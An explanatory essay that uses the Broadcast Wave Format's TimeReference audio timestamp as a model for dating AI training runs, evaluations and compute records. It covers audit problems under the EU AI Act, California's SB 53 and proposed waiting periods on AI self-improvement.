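# The Broadcast Wave Format timestamp as a model for dating AI training runs and compute records

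## Why would an AI audit need to know when something ran?

A Broadcast Wave Format (BWF) file is a WAV audio file with an added block of standard metadata. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published the format in 1997. One field in the block, TimeReference, gives the start of a recording as the number of audio samples since midnight, and sound editors use it to line up recordings from separate machines. A similar field in the logs of AI training, testing and computing might let an outsider reconstruct what ran when. Nobody seems to have published a proposal for this, so the comparison is an untested analogy.

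### What an AI developer's records consist of

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers called weights. A training run is a single computation, continuous or resumed, that produces or changes the weights. For the biggest models, it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Chips fail during a run, so engineers regularly save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one when something breaks.

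A training run produces many checkpoints, and customers rarely use one straight from the first long run, called pretraining. Developers take a pretraining checkpoint and train it further in shorter runs to make it follow instructions, reason at length or refuse dangerous requests. They may keep adjusting it after release. "The day training ended" could therefore mean several different dates, and a rule that depends on it has to specify which one.

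During training, the software writes a log line every so many steps, usually with the step number, a measure of the model's error and the time. The scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, keeps a compute record of which chips worked on which job and for how long. When staff test a checkpoint, for instance to see whether it can write working attack code, they record the checkpoint, the test, the result and the time in an evaluation log.

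These logs usually come from different machines, each with its own clock. Most servers keep Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's common civil time scale, but some are set up carelessly, and a line stamped 02:30 with no time zone could refer to two dozen or more different moments. A local time can be ambiguous even when the place is known, because 02:30 happens twice in Paris on the night the clocks go back.

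Two parties will come up again and again. The operator is the company or state that runs the chips and has to answer for them. The auditor is the outside party that checks the operator's records: a regulator, a licensed firm, perhaps inspectors from another country. (Some papers call them the Prover and the Verifier.)

An auditor often won't get to hold the weights, which are among the operator's most valuable secrets. The operator can instead hand over a hash of a checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. If the operator later reveals the checkpoint, or shows it only inside a secure room, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that it is the same one. A digital signature ties a statement to the holder of a secret key, because only that holder can make the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. But neither a hash nor a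 signature contains a time, so an operator can sign a statement today with last month's date on it and the signature will still be valid.

### Lining up, ordering and dating

"When did it run?" bundles together three tasks, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

Lining up means fitting records from different machines onto one timeline. Suppose the clock on an evaluation server runs four minutes ahead of the clock on the training cluster. An auditor who finds the same event in both logs, such as the transfer of a checkpoint between the machines, can measure this gap without knowing the true time. Subtracting four minutes from every time in the evaluation log then lines up the two logs, as long as the gap stays at four minutes.

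Ordering means showing that one event came before another. An auditor can sometimes do this without a clock. A log line that contains the hash of a checkpoint must have been written after the checkpoint was created, because nobody can compute the hash of weights that do not exist yet. But the hash does not show whether the line was written a minute later or a year later.

Dating an event means assigning it a calendar date that an outsider has reason to believe. If an operator sets every clock in the building back thirty days before starting work, the logs will remain consistent and the events will appear in the right order. Every date will be wrong, though, and the records may contain nothing that reveals the error. To detect it, an auditor needs at least one link between the records and something the operator does not control.

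TimeReference serves the first of these purposes, lining up recordings. Sound editors usually need nothing more, since few people on a film set gain anything by lying about the time. But an AI operator under a legal deadline may have a reason to lie about when a run took place.

### Duties in law that turn on dates

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider of a general-purpose AI model (the company that puts it on the market, often the operator or the operator's customer) must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once the model meets the condition for "systemic risk" or it becomes known that it will. The notification must include the information showing that the model meets the condition or will meet it.

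The usual trigger is an amount of arithmetic. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a survey of governance mechanisms, lists as in force the EU presumption that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total is cumulative. If *n* chips each sustain *r* operations per second, the run crosses the line after

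*t* = 10^25 / (*n* × *r*) seconds.

As an illustration, a training run on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, would cross 10^25 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each, it would cross after 100,000 seconds, a little under 28 hours. The checkpoints just before and just after the crossing look alike, so an auditor can date it only by adding up a dated compute record from the start of the run, including pauses and restarts.

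The two weeks often start before the model crosses the threshold, because they can begin when it "becomes known" that the model will reach it. The Act's preamble, in *Recital 112* (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), explains that training takes considerable planning and that providers allocate computing resources in advance. A company that books enough chips for 10^26 operations presumably knows on the day of the booking. Ansari describes compute thresholds as imposing their obligations when the training run is complete, which is too late for this duty. The date that matters may be recorded in a budget approval or an email rather than in a chip log.

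Providers of general-purpose models must also keep technical documentation, which under Annex XI of the Act includes the computing resources used for training and the "training time". That phrase most naturally means a duration, so a provider could write "94 days" without giving a calendar date. An auditor would then know how long the run took but not whether it ended in March or June.

Articles 12 and 19 deal with logs closer to the kind relevant to the BWF comparison. Article 12 requires providers to build high-risk AI systems (such as those for hiring, credit scoring or border control) so that they automatically record events over their lifetime. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, the logs must include the start and end date and time of each use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's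 purpose, and for at least six months. However, these logs cover the use of a finished system and would not record a training run. Neither article specifies a reference clock or a tolerance for error.

Not all of this applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the "Digital Omnibus on AI". Under the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, so the two-week notice and the documentation duty already bind providers in December 2026. The article on fines for those providers has applied since 2 August 2026. The logging duties, which contain the Act's most detailed demands about timestamps, do not bind anyone yet. According to *Article 113 entry into force and application*, the sections that contain them apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from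 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they belong to products under EU safety law. Legislators explained in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that technical standards and national authorities had come late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of models that take more than 10^26 operations to train. Its deadlines are short:

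- A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.
- If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.
- Before deploying a new frontier model, or at the same time, the developer must publish a transparency report on it.
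- A large developer (one with over $500 million in annual revenue) must publish any material change to its safety framework within 30 days, and must send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule.

The incident deadlines run from discovery, which again depends on what people knew. A machine can record when it raised an alarm and when an employee opened the message, but not whether the employee understood it, so the date of discovery could still be disputed even with a perfect clock. The transparency report is easier to check because its publication date is public, as is the deployment date for a model on general release.

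### A waiting period before AI helps build its successor

None of those duties sets how long a developer must hold a model back. A proposal from late 2026 would, and it depends on dates more than any current law does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to improve the next generation, and Amodei fears a version in which models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding.

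The speed limit is a waiting period. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage, under which a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone could use it to enhance future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait. It will not apply a frontier-advancing model to capability research for the first 14 days after training it, according to the wording quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Amodei calls this an experiment and has said that the delay could grow over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

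To enforce such a rule, an auditor has to establish the day training ended and the day someone first used the model to help improve other models. An operator in a hurry gains by backdating the end of training or postdating the first use.

Suppose training ends on 1 March 2027 and a 60-day wait then runs to 30 April. If the operator gets the auditor to accept 1 February as the end date instead, the wait ends on 2 April, and the real delay shrinks from 60 days to 32. The operator can do this without changing a clock, by naming an early February checkpoint as the finished model and describing the following month of training as polish.

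The operator could also start using the model for research on 10 April but log the start date as 30 April. Or the log could have the right date but the wrong purpose. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, a newsletter account of the plan, that Anthropic's 14-day wait still permits safety and security work with the model. A job that tests a model's defences may look much like one that makes it more capable in the scheduler's records, and an auditor couldn't tell them apart from a timestamp.

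To confirm that a model was first used on 30 April, an auditor needs more than an honest entry for that day. The auditor also needs some assurance that the log is complete, because the claim implies that there was no earlier use. First use is also inference, the running of a trained model, which the compute thresholds in Ansari's survey exclude entirely. Records that a company keeps to count training operations would not contain it.

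*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which appeared some weeks before Amodei's essay, proposes a more exact version of the rule. Developers could not use a checkpoint internally for anything but safety testing until a set number of calendar days after they filed its hash with an auditor. The number would start at 10 and might rise to 90. Further training of the checkpoint's own weights would not count as use. Annawang considered blocking that too, but decided against it partly because it would give developers a reason to pull out fewer checkpoints for testing.

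The auditor records the filing date, so an operator can no longer backdate it alone, and each day of delay in filing pushes deployment back a day. The operator can still file too early, with a half-trained checkpoint, and hope to deploy a better one when the wait ends. Under a strict reading that fails, because further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. But annawang also lists looser options, in which the clock could start from the first checkpoint, or from any checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the one the developer finally deploys. Under either option, filing early could work again, and disputes would be about how much a file has changed since it was filed rather than when it existed.

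Whether an operator would benefit from dating a run too early or too late depends on the rule, as the table shows. The entries in the last column are inferences from the rules.

| Rule | Event that needs a date | False date that would help the operator |
|---|---|---|
| EU notice, Article 52 | Model meets the threshold, or provider learns that it will | Later |
| SB 53 incident report | Developer discovers the incident | Later |
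| SB 53 transparency report | Developer deploys the model | Later |
| Waiting period, start | Training ends | Earlier |
| Waiting period, end | First use in capability research | Later |

This gives an auditor some leverage. An operator who wants a short wait will claim that training ended early, but then the run must also have crossed 10^25 operations by that earlier date, so the notice to the European Commission may have been late. A date that helps the operator with one authority can therefore hurt it with another, but only if the authorities compare what the operator has told each of them.

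### Reactions to the waiting period

Amodei's critics disagree about whether the plan does too little or burdens the wrong people too heavily. Lifland supports the waiting period and wants a longer one. The AI Futures Project modeled a 60-to-90-day wait, in effect from January 2027, that applies to every incremental improvement. In the model, this delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls the assumption that every improvement is covered generous. The actual proposal applies to models with significantly greater capabilities, and a company might stay below that threshold by releasing many small improvements. The uncertainty around these medians is also wide.

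Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They argue that the effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. They ran the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement between the two estimates doesn't independently confirm either.

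Lifland's larger objection is strategic. Amodei mentions international coordination only sparingly and regards a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international deal. Within the United States, he trusts caps on the computing power companies may use for AI research more than blocking models at capability thresholds. Such a cap would also need dated compute records, because it limits how much computing a company does in a given period.

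Häggström finds the 14-day commitment almost too small to comment on. His post supposes that six more generations of Claude stand between the start of self-improvement and the dangerous stage, so the waits would total 84 days. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, that delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects this is a slight underestimate.

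David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, attacked the plan from the opposite side, calling it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large companies they bind. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) explains that the requirements are fixed costs, which a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb and a business with many small custom models cannot. Parekh describes the framework as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. If a law kept to that scope, most of those custom models would fall outside it, but it is unclear whether Congress would keep to it. Sacks was attacking the plan as a whole, but reliable timekeeping would add another fixed cost. A timestamp field that every machine can fill in cheaply would be easier to defend against his objection than a new body of inspectors.

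Critics complain that the waits are short, but they don't mention that a given dating error matters more when the wait is shorter. If an auditor can date the end of training only to within two weeks, a 90-day wait stays mostly intact, a 60-day wait may lose nearly a quarter of its length, and Anthropic's 14-day wait may disappear entirely.

### One question to carry forward

Most of these difficulties already arise when an auditor checks whether the operator tested a checkpoint before deploying it. This case is much simpler, and it matters even without new legislation.

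Suppose an evaluation log dates a safety test to 8 May, and the model was publicly released on 10 May. Those dates alone don't prove that the released model was tested before release. The developer may have trained the model further on 9 May, so that the test covered a different set of weights. To check, the auditor would have to compare the hash in the evaluation log with the hash of the model customers are using. Even if the hashes match, the test may have run on 12 May, on a server whose clock was four days slow. The auditor could catch that by comparing the server's log with the compute record, if the compute record came from a machine with a better clock. But if the operator wrote both records after the fact, giving each the hash of the released checkpoint and a date of 8 May, the records will match, and only evidence from outside the operator's control could show that no such test took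 place on 8 May.

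## How does the Broadcast Wave timestamp work, and what does it leave unproved?

Film crews usually record the picture on a camera and the sound on a separate machine. The practice dates from when most film cameras could not record sound. Crews have kept it because a sound recordist wants good microphone inputs and a track for each actor, and often has to stand well away from the camera. One sound recorder can also serve three cameras at once. The sound then has to be matched to the picture. Radio producers have no pictures, but they have to match separate sound recordings when two people in different cities each record their own end of a conversation, or when a backup machine runs at a concert.

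An editor then has to line up the sound with the picture. Traditionally, an assistant claps the two sticks of a clapperboard in front of the lens, and the editor slides the sound along until the bang falls on the frame where the sticks meet. This needs no clock, but someone has to do it for every take, and it fails if the camera starts after the clap. With BWF, editing software can compare the start times in the files instead.

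### The block that holds the timestamp

A digital recorder measures the sound wave many thousands of times a second, and each measurement is called a sample. Film and television crews mostly use 48,000 samples a second. A WAV file is made up of chunks, which are blocks of data that each start with a four-character name and a length. One chunk holds the samples, and the format chunk gives the sample rate.

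The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) added a chunk named bext, for "broadcast extension". Its latest layout is in the EBU's *Specification of the Broadcast Wave Format (BWF)* (2011), which engineers usually cite as Tech 3285.

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 256 | Free text |
| Originator | 32 | Name of the producer |
| OriginatorReference | 32 | The producer's own reference for the recording |
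| OriginationDate | 10 | Year, month and day |
| OriginationTime | 8 | Hour, minute and second |
| TimeReference | 8 | Samples from midnight to the start of the recording |
| Version | 2 | Version of the bext layout |
| UMID | 64 | Identifier in a film and television standard |
| Loudness | 10 | Five loudness measurements |
| Reserved | 180 | Zeros, for future use |
| CodingHistory | Any length | One line for each time someone encoded the sound |

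Without CodingHistory, the block takes up 602 bytes, about as much as two milliseconds of stereo sound at 48,000 samples a second and 24 bits a sample.

OriginationDate and OriginationTime are plain text. They are precise only to the second, and a second of film contains 24 frames, so an editor can't use them to match speech to lip movements. TimeReference can express the recording's start time to the nearest sample, about 21 millionths of a second.

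The UMID, or Unique Material Identifier, comes from the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers and has a 32-byte form and a 64-byte form. The longer form has room to record when, where and by whom the material was made, but this space often stays empty. The Federal Agencies Digital Guidelines Initiative (FADGI), a group of US agencies that agree on common methods for digitising their collections, reported in its *Guidelines for Embedding Metadata in Broadcast WAVE Files* (2021) that no federal agency was using UMIDs for audio.

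OriginatorReference can also identify a recording. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, publishes its own text of the format. The ITU's *File format for the exchange of audio programme materials with metadata* (2023) includes a recipe for the field, and one of its examples is ITRAI0DA88396FG34712532498748726. The first characters stand for Italy and the broadcaster RAI, the next twelve for the model and serial number of a Tascam recorder, and 125324 for a start time of 12:53:24. The last eight are a random number. A file that follows the recipe contains its start time in both OriginationTime and OriginatorReference.

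CodingHistory is the part of the block most like a log. Each program that re-encodes the sound must add a line. In another of the ITU examples, the first line names the machine that played an analogue tape, the second names the converter that digitised it, and the third names the card through which the sound reached the file. An archivist can see the order of the steps, but the standard parts of each line don't include a date.

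### From a clock time to a sample count

The arithmetic behind TimeReference is a single multiplication:

TimeReference = seconds since midnight × samples per second

Suppose one recorder starts at 14:03:27.5. That is 14 × 3,600 + 3 × 60 + 27.5 = 50,607.5 seconds after midnight, so at 48,000 samples a second the field holds 2,429,160,000. A second recorder starts at 14:03:30, which is 50,610 seconds after midnight, and writes 2,429,280,000. The difference is 120,000 samples, so the editing program starts the second file 2.5 seconds after the first one starts.

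Each machine calculates the number of samples since midnight from a clock reading taken when recording begins, so any error in the clock makes the count wrong too. If both clocks are wrong by the same amount, subtracting one count from the other removes the error and the files still line up.

The EBU splits the 64-bit number into a low half and a high half of 32 bits each. A full day at 48,000 samples a second comes to 4,147,200,000 samples, which just fits in the low half, whose limit is 4,294,967,295. At 96,000 samples a second, the count exceeds that limit at about 12:25:39. A program that ignored the high half would give correct times all day at the lower rate, but at the higher rate it would place any recording that started after that point almost twelve and a half hours too early.

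### When software has the wrong rate

TimeReference gives a sample count but not the sample rate, so software has to take the rate from the format chunk to calculate the start time. A conversion program might change the first file to 44,100 samples a second, the rate for compact discs, but copy the old TimeReference unchanged. The next program to read the file would then divide 2,429,160,000 by 44,100 and get about 55,083 seconds, so the recording would appear to start at about 15:18:03 instead of 14:03:27.5.

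An error of an hour and a quarter is easy to notice. But if both files go through the same faulty conversion, their timestamps shift by nearly the same amount, and the gap between them grows only from 2.5 seconds to 2.72. An editor would see speech about five frames out of place and could easily blame something else.

A later addition, the iXML chunk, lets software catch this. It stores labelled data as XML text, and it grew out of a meeting of manufacturers, software designers and users that the Institute of Professional Sound hosted in London on 8 July 2004. The iXML entries written by Sonosax recorders include the count of samples since midnight, the file's sample rate and the sample rate of the converter that digitised the sound (Sonosax, 2011). The manual for a Sound Devices recorder lists a separate "timecode sample rate" that appears in iXML but not in bext. A program that finds 44,100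 in the format chunk and 48,000 beside the timestamp can work out that the count belongs to the higher rate. CodingHistory may also contain a clue, if it has a line at 48,000 followed by one at 44,100.

iXML also records the frame rate, which matters because many recorders take their start time from timecode. Timecode labels each frame of picture with hours, minutes, seconds and a frame number, such as 14:03:27:15. American colour television runs at about 29.97 frames a second instead of 30, a rate that MovieLabs, a research company that the Hollywood studios set up, traces to interference between the sound and picture signals. If the timecode still counts 30 frames to each of its seconds, an hour of timecode lasts about 3,603.6 real seconds. Software that reads 14:03:27:15 at 30 frames a second gets 50,607.5 seconds after midnight, but at 29.97 it gets about 50,658.1. A single wrong setting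 on the recorder therefore moves an afternoon start by more than 50 seconds.

Editing programs have handled such mismatches differently. In *How Final Cut and Avid Import BWF Time Code Metadata*, an undated note about older software, Sound Devices warned that Apple's Final Cut Pro changed the playback speed of a file whose iXML frame rate differed from the project's, so sound and picture drifted apart even when the metadata was correct. Avid's Media Composer left the speed alone and prompted the operator to choose the frame rate for the start time.

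iXML can't guarantee a repair, because a recorder may leave out any of its entries. The Institute of Professional Sound tells software writers not to assume that any particular one is present. The documentation of a program that reads these files, wavinfo's *iXML Production Recorder Metadata*, has a blunter description of the manufacturers: apart from a few key entries, they "mostly do their own thing".

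### Two clocks that run at different speeds

Even two files with perfect start times can slip out of step. Each recorder takes its pace from a quartz crystal, and no two crystals vibrate at exactly the same rate. If two recorders differ by 10 parts per million, then after an hour they are

3,600 seconds × 10 / 1,000,000 = 0.036 seconds

apart, or 36 milliseconds. At 25 frames a second a frame lasts 40 milliseconds, so the error is nearly a full frame. After a three-hour concert it is 108 milliseconds, and a singer's lips are visibly out of step with the words. One recorder has simply taken 1,728 more samples an hour than the other, and when software plays both files at a nominal 48,000 samples a second, the longer file lags further and further behind.

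A BWF file has one timestamp however long the recording lasts. That timestamp, TimeReference, describes only the first sample, so it can't reveal clock drift. By contrast, an older edition of *Data Format Definition*, part of a telemetry standard for test ranges, requires a recorder with a time source to write a fresh time packet at least once a second. If the reference clock is good, an engineer can measure the drift by comparing the packets with the sample count.

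Crews deal with drift outside the file. They can send continuous timecode from a master clock to every machine, or set each machine from the master in the morning and again at lunch. Both methods keep the starting times in agreement, but between settings the machines run on their own crystals. To keep them at the same speed, the crew needs a shared word clock, an electrical signal with one pulse for each sample. Every converter measures on the pulse, so an hour of recording contains the same number of samples on each machine.

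A word clock carries no time of day, and it can run at the wrong rate without causing problems in the edit. If the master runs 10 parts per million fast, every recorder runs fast with it and the files still line up. They drift from UTC by 36 milliseconds an hour, which matters only when someone compares them with something timed by another clock. The bext block has no field to record whether the crew used a shared clock.

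### Why the format spread

Despite these gaps, BWF became a standard format for professional sound. The Library of Congress uses it for the master copies of mono and stereo recordings it digitises. The Library's *Broadcast WAVE Audio File Format, Version 1* notes that a committee of the Recording Academy, which presents the Grammy awards, recommended BWF for delivering music to record companies. No law required this adoption, and the ITU describes compliance with its text on the format as voluntary.

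The design made the format easy to adopt. The EBU started from WAV, which computers everywhere could already play, and Microsoft's rules for WAV required programs to ignore chunks they did not recognise. A BWF file therefore plays in any WAV program, although a program without BWF support can't read the timestamp. The ITU gives this compatibility with commercial formats as a reason for the design, since it reduces the work for industry. The ITU also wanted a "minimum set" of broadcast information in every file. The block is compulsory but small, and a recorder can leave much of it blank.

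The EBU also reserved 254 bytes in the 1997 version for later additions. It used 64 of them for the UMID in July 2001 and another 10 for loudness in May 2011, leaving 180. Because the new fields came out of the reserved space, the older fields stayed where they were. TimeReference has occupied bytes 339 to 346 of the block since 1997, so a program from that year can still find it in a file made today.

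The EBU also requires BWF programs to pass on chunks they do not understand. Manufacturers could therefore introduce iXML in 2004 without waiting for a new version of Tech 3285, and older programs that obeyed the rule would keep the chunk intact. But if a program cuts ten seconds from the front of a recording, corrects TimeReference and passes on an iXML chunk it can't read, the start time in that chunk will be ten seconds too early. The EBU warns that the integrity of such data is not guaranteed.

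We can only infer how much each of these choices contributed to BWF's success. The standards bodies give them as reasons for the design, but nobody has compared BWF with an otherwise similar format that lacked them.

Several current texts describe the format. The ITU edition of May 2023 defines TimeReference as the EBU does, but it has no loudness fields and reserves 190 bytes. It adds an optional chunk for descriptions in scripts that the original block can't represent, such as Japanese. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard, *File format for professional transfer and exchange of digital audio data* (2019), derives from an Audio Engineering Society standard and is compatible with the EBU, ITU and Japanese variants. It also has an optional extension for files over 4 gigabytes, the limit for an ordinary WAV file. Eight tracks at 48,000 samples a second and 24 bits a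 sample reach that limit in about 62 minutes.

The ITU's successor format, BW64, removes the 4-gigabyte limit on file size. Under the ITU's *Long-form file format for the international exchange of audio programme materials* (2025), a recorder starts with an ordinary WAV file containing a dummy chunk named JUNK. If the file grows past 4 gigabytes, the recorder renames the chunk, writes the larger sizes into it and keeps recording. BW64 files keep the .wav extension so that old software can still open them and read the audio.

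The bext block may remain in a BW64 file, but the ITU wants software to convert the block's contents to XML. TimeReference then becomes the programme's start time in hours, minutes and seconds. A reader no longer needs the sample rate to interpret it, so the 44,100 error can't arise after a correct conversion. The start time is optional in the audio metadata model behind BW64, but the EBU recommends including it if it is known.

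### What the field leaves out

TimeReference counts samples since midnight and contains no date. Suppose one recorder starts at 23:59:50 and another starts 15 seconds later, at 00:00:05, both recording 48,000 samples a second. Their counts are 4,146,720,000 and 240,000, and subtracting them places the second start almost a day before the first. A program needs OriginationDate to get the order right. The EBU had room to include the date in TimeReference, since 64 bits could count every sample at that rate for about 12 million years.

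The bext block has no time zone field. FADGI treats OriginationDate and OriginationTime as local to the archive and points out that bext has no room for the international notation that ties a date and time to UTC. If recorders in London and New York start at the same instant in January, each on local time, their counts differ by five hours, or 864 million samples at 48 kHz. An editor who knows where the machines were can correct for this, but the block has no dedicated field for their location.

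It also has no field for the clock that supplied the time, which could be a satellite receiver, a master timecode generator or the recordist's phone. The timestamp might not even be a time of day. By a convention that MovieLabs describes, a programme starts at timecode 1:00:00:00 and everything before that is lead-in. At 48,000 samples a second, a file made to this convention could have a TimeReference of 172,800,000, the same value a recorder would write if it started at one in the morning. FADGI's sample value for the field is 2374, which at the same rate is about a twentieth of a second after midnight. Presumably it stands for a position within a set of related files, since an archivist is unlikely to have started work at that hour.

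The block also doesn't record how accurate the time is, and a count to the nearest sample can seem more precise than it is. A recorder whose clock is two seconds slow can still write 2,429,160,000. If the recorder takes its start time from timecode that counts only whole frames, then at 25 frames a second the count moves in steps of 1,920 samples, and the last few digits give an editor no information about when the sound began.

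Engineers elsewhere have built some of these things into their signals. *IRIG Time Code Basics*, by the German clock manufacturer Meinberg, compares several time codes. Two of them, which follow the IEEE 1344 and IEEE C37.118 standards, carry a two-digit year, the offset from UTC, flags for daylight saving and leap seconds, and an indicator of time quality. The telemetry format has a setting for the time source, which can be "none". These additions help users interpret a time, but they would not stop someone from sending a false time with an excellent quality rating.

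Finally, Tech 3285 has no hash or digital signature for the time fields. An outsider who receives a BWF file can't tell from the block whether its TimeReference is the one the recorder wrote. (Ways to bind a record to a time, so that later changes show, come later.)

### Why archivists need to edit the fields

The absence of a lock is mostly an advantage for people who use BWF, because archivists need to change a date when they find out more about a recording. The EBU defines OriginationDate as the date of creation of the audio sequence, so if an archive digitises a 1955 tape in 2005, the field could refer to either year. FADGI tells US agencies to use the date of the digital file. It also permits a year without a month or a day, and a range such as 2002--2003, because archivists often don't know the exact date. FADGI similarly warns that titles and copyright notices inside a file may be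 out of date, and that users should follow the identifiers to the archive's own catalogue for better information.

Archivists also adapt the fields to their own needs. FADGI's guideline puts a catalogue number in OriginatorReference, where the EBU specifies an identifier that includes the serial number and start time. FADGI states in *BEXT Audio Metadata Information* that this does not comply with the EBU's use of the field. An agency that follows FADGI therefore gains a link to its catalogue but loses the second copy of the start time.

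Since 2010 the agencies have had a free tool for this work, BWF MetaEdit, which AVPreserve designed and MediaArea developed. According to FADGI's *Embedded Metadata in Broadcast WAVE Files*, users can import, edit, embed and export the metadata of WAV files. MediaArea's *Announcing BWF MetaEdit 20.05!* (2020) introduced an option to fill all open files with one value. That could save an archivist from correcting 300 files one by one after a machine was set to the wrong year.

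BWF MetaEdit mainly checks the format of what users enter. FADGI lists rules that limit OriginationDate to 10 bytes and TimeReference to 8, but a false time in the correct format passes. Users can also switch individual rules on or off, according to *BWF MetaEdit* on the digital preservation wiki COPTR.

BWF MetaEdit can add an MD5 checksum, a kind of hash, but the FADGI version covers only the sound. This suits archives, which need to correct dates without invalidating the check that the audio is intact, but it leaves the date unprotected. Anyone could add 172,800,000 to the TimeReference in the earlier example, moving the start from 14:03:27.5 to 15:03:27.5, and the checksum would still match.

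A forger might leave the old time in the iXML chunk or in an EBU-style OriginatorReference, and an investigator who compared the copies would notice. If the forger changed every copy, the investigator would need evidence from outside the metadata, such as the faint hum of mains electricity in the recording.

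## What would a comparable time reference for AI logs have to record?

Most software for training and testing AI models already records times. But each program has its own format, and an auditor with several logs would have to work out which entries belong to the same run before comparing their times.

### What current tools record

Slurm, an open-source scheduler common on research clusters, stores the submission, start and end time of every job and the machines it ran on. According to its documentation, the reporting command prints these times to the second without a time zone, unless the user chooses another format. Kubernetes, another common system for running jobs on clusters, writes its times in UTC and labels them that way. If a failed job returns to the queue under the same number, Slurm's reporting command shows only the latest attempt by default. An auditor with the default printout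 for a job that had restarted five times would see one start time instead of six.

Training software keeps its own log inside the job. TensorBoard, a tool for plotting a run's progress, reads files that pair each measurement with a step number and a time in seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. This is close to what an AI version of the BWF field would need. The time normally comes from the machine's clock, but PyTorch, a widely used training library, lets the programmer enter a different time. Nvidia's Megatron-LM prints the date and time, without a time zone, next to the step number and the number of training examples so far. Hugging Face's Trainer program saves a history of steps and error measurements with each checkpoint, but without clock times.

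A checkpoint file may contain no date. The example in PyTorch's tutorial saves the weights, the latest error, the number of passes through the data and the internal values needed to resume training. A developer can add a time but has to remember to do so. The file system dates the file, but copying it to another machine usually replaces that date.

Evaluation tools tend to record the time better than they record what they tested. Inspect, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute, logs when an evaluation started and finished and timestamps each event. But it identifies the model by name, which can stay the same when the weights change. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, stores the date in seconds since 1970. Its separate start and end times count from an arbitrary zero, such as the moment the machine last booted, so they only show how long the evaluation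 took.

Suppose a training job in Paris saves its last checkpoint and ends at 09:00 UTC on 8 May 2027. Slurm would print the end time as 2027-05-08T11:00:00. A TensorBoard file would record it as 1809766800, and Hugging Face's history would have only a step number, such as 18,000. Software can convert the Slurm time to the TensorBoard time if somebody has recorded the time zone. The step number can't be dated without another log that links it to a clock time.

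### A proposal to log every job

In November, Dean and Larsen (2026) proposed a more uniform record in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want AI companies to publish Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), regular reports on how much computing goes to each purpose, checked by an outside auditor. Their larger aim is to slow AI development by moving chips away from research that makes models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. In the blog version (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they say they published quickly because the matter is urgent and are not very confident in any given detail.

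Each company would keep a database covering all the computing it uses, measured in GPU-hours. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and one chip running for one hour is one GPU-hour.) Every entry would have the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and a "time window". The other columns depend on the type of work:

| Workload | User | Model | Data | Transcript | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
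| Research and development (R&D) | Owner of the job | Not required | Code and datasets | Not required | Jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it |
| External inference (serving customers) | Customer's key or login | Required | Tokens | Required, with a privacy exception | Whether it feeds into training |
| Internal inference | Employee's or program's key | Required | Tokens | Required, with a privacy exception | AI research jobs it launched, and whether it feeds into training |
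| Monitoring | Owner of the job | Required | Tokens | Required, with a privacy exception | The work it monitors |

Tokens are the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. The privacy exception covers customers whose contracts forbid the company from keeping their prompts and answers.

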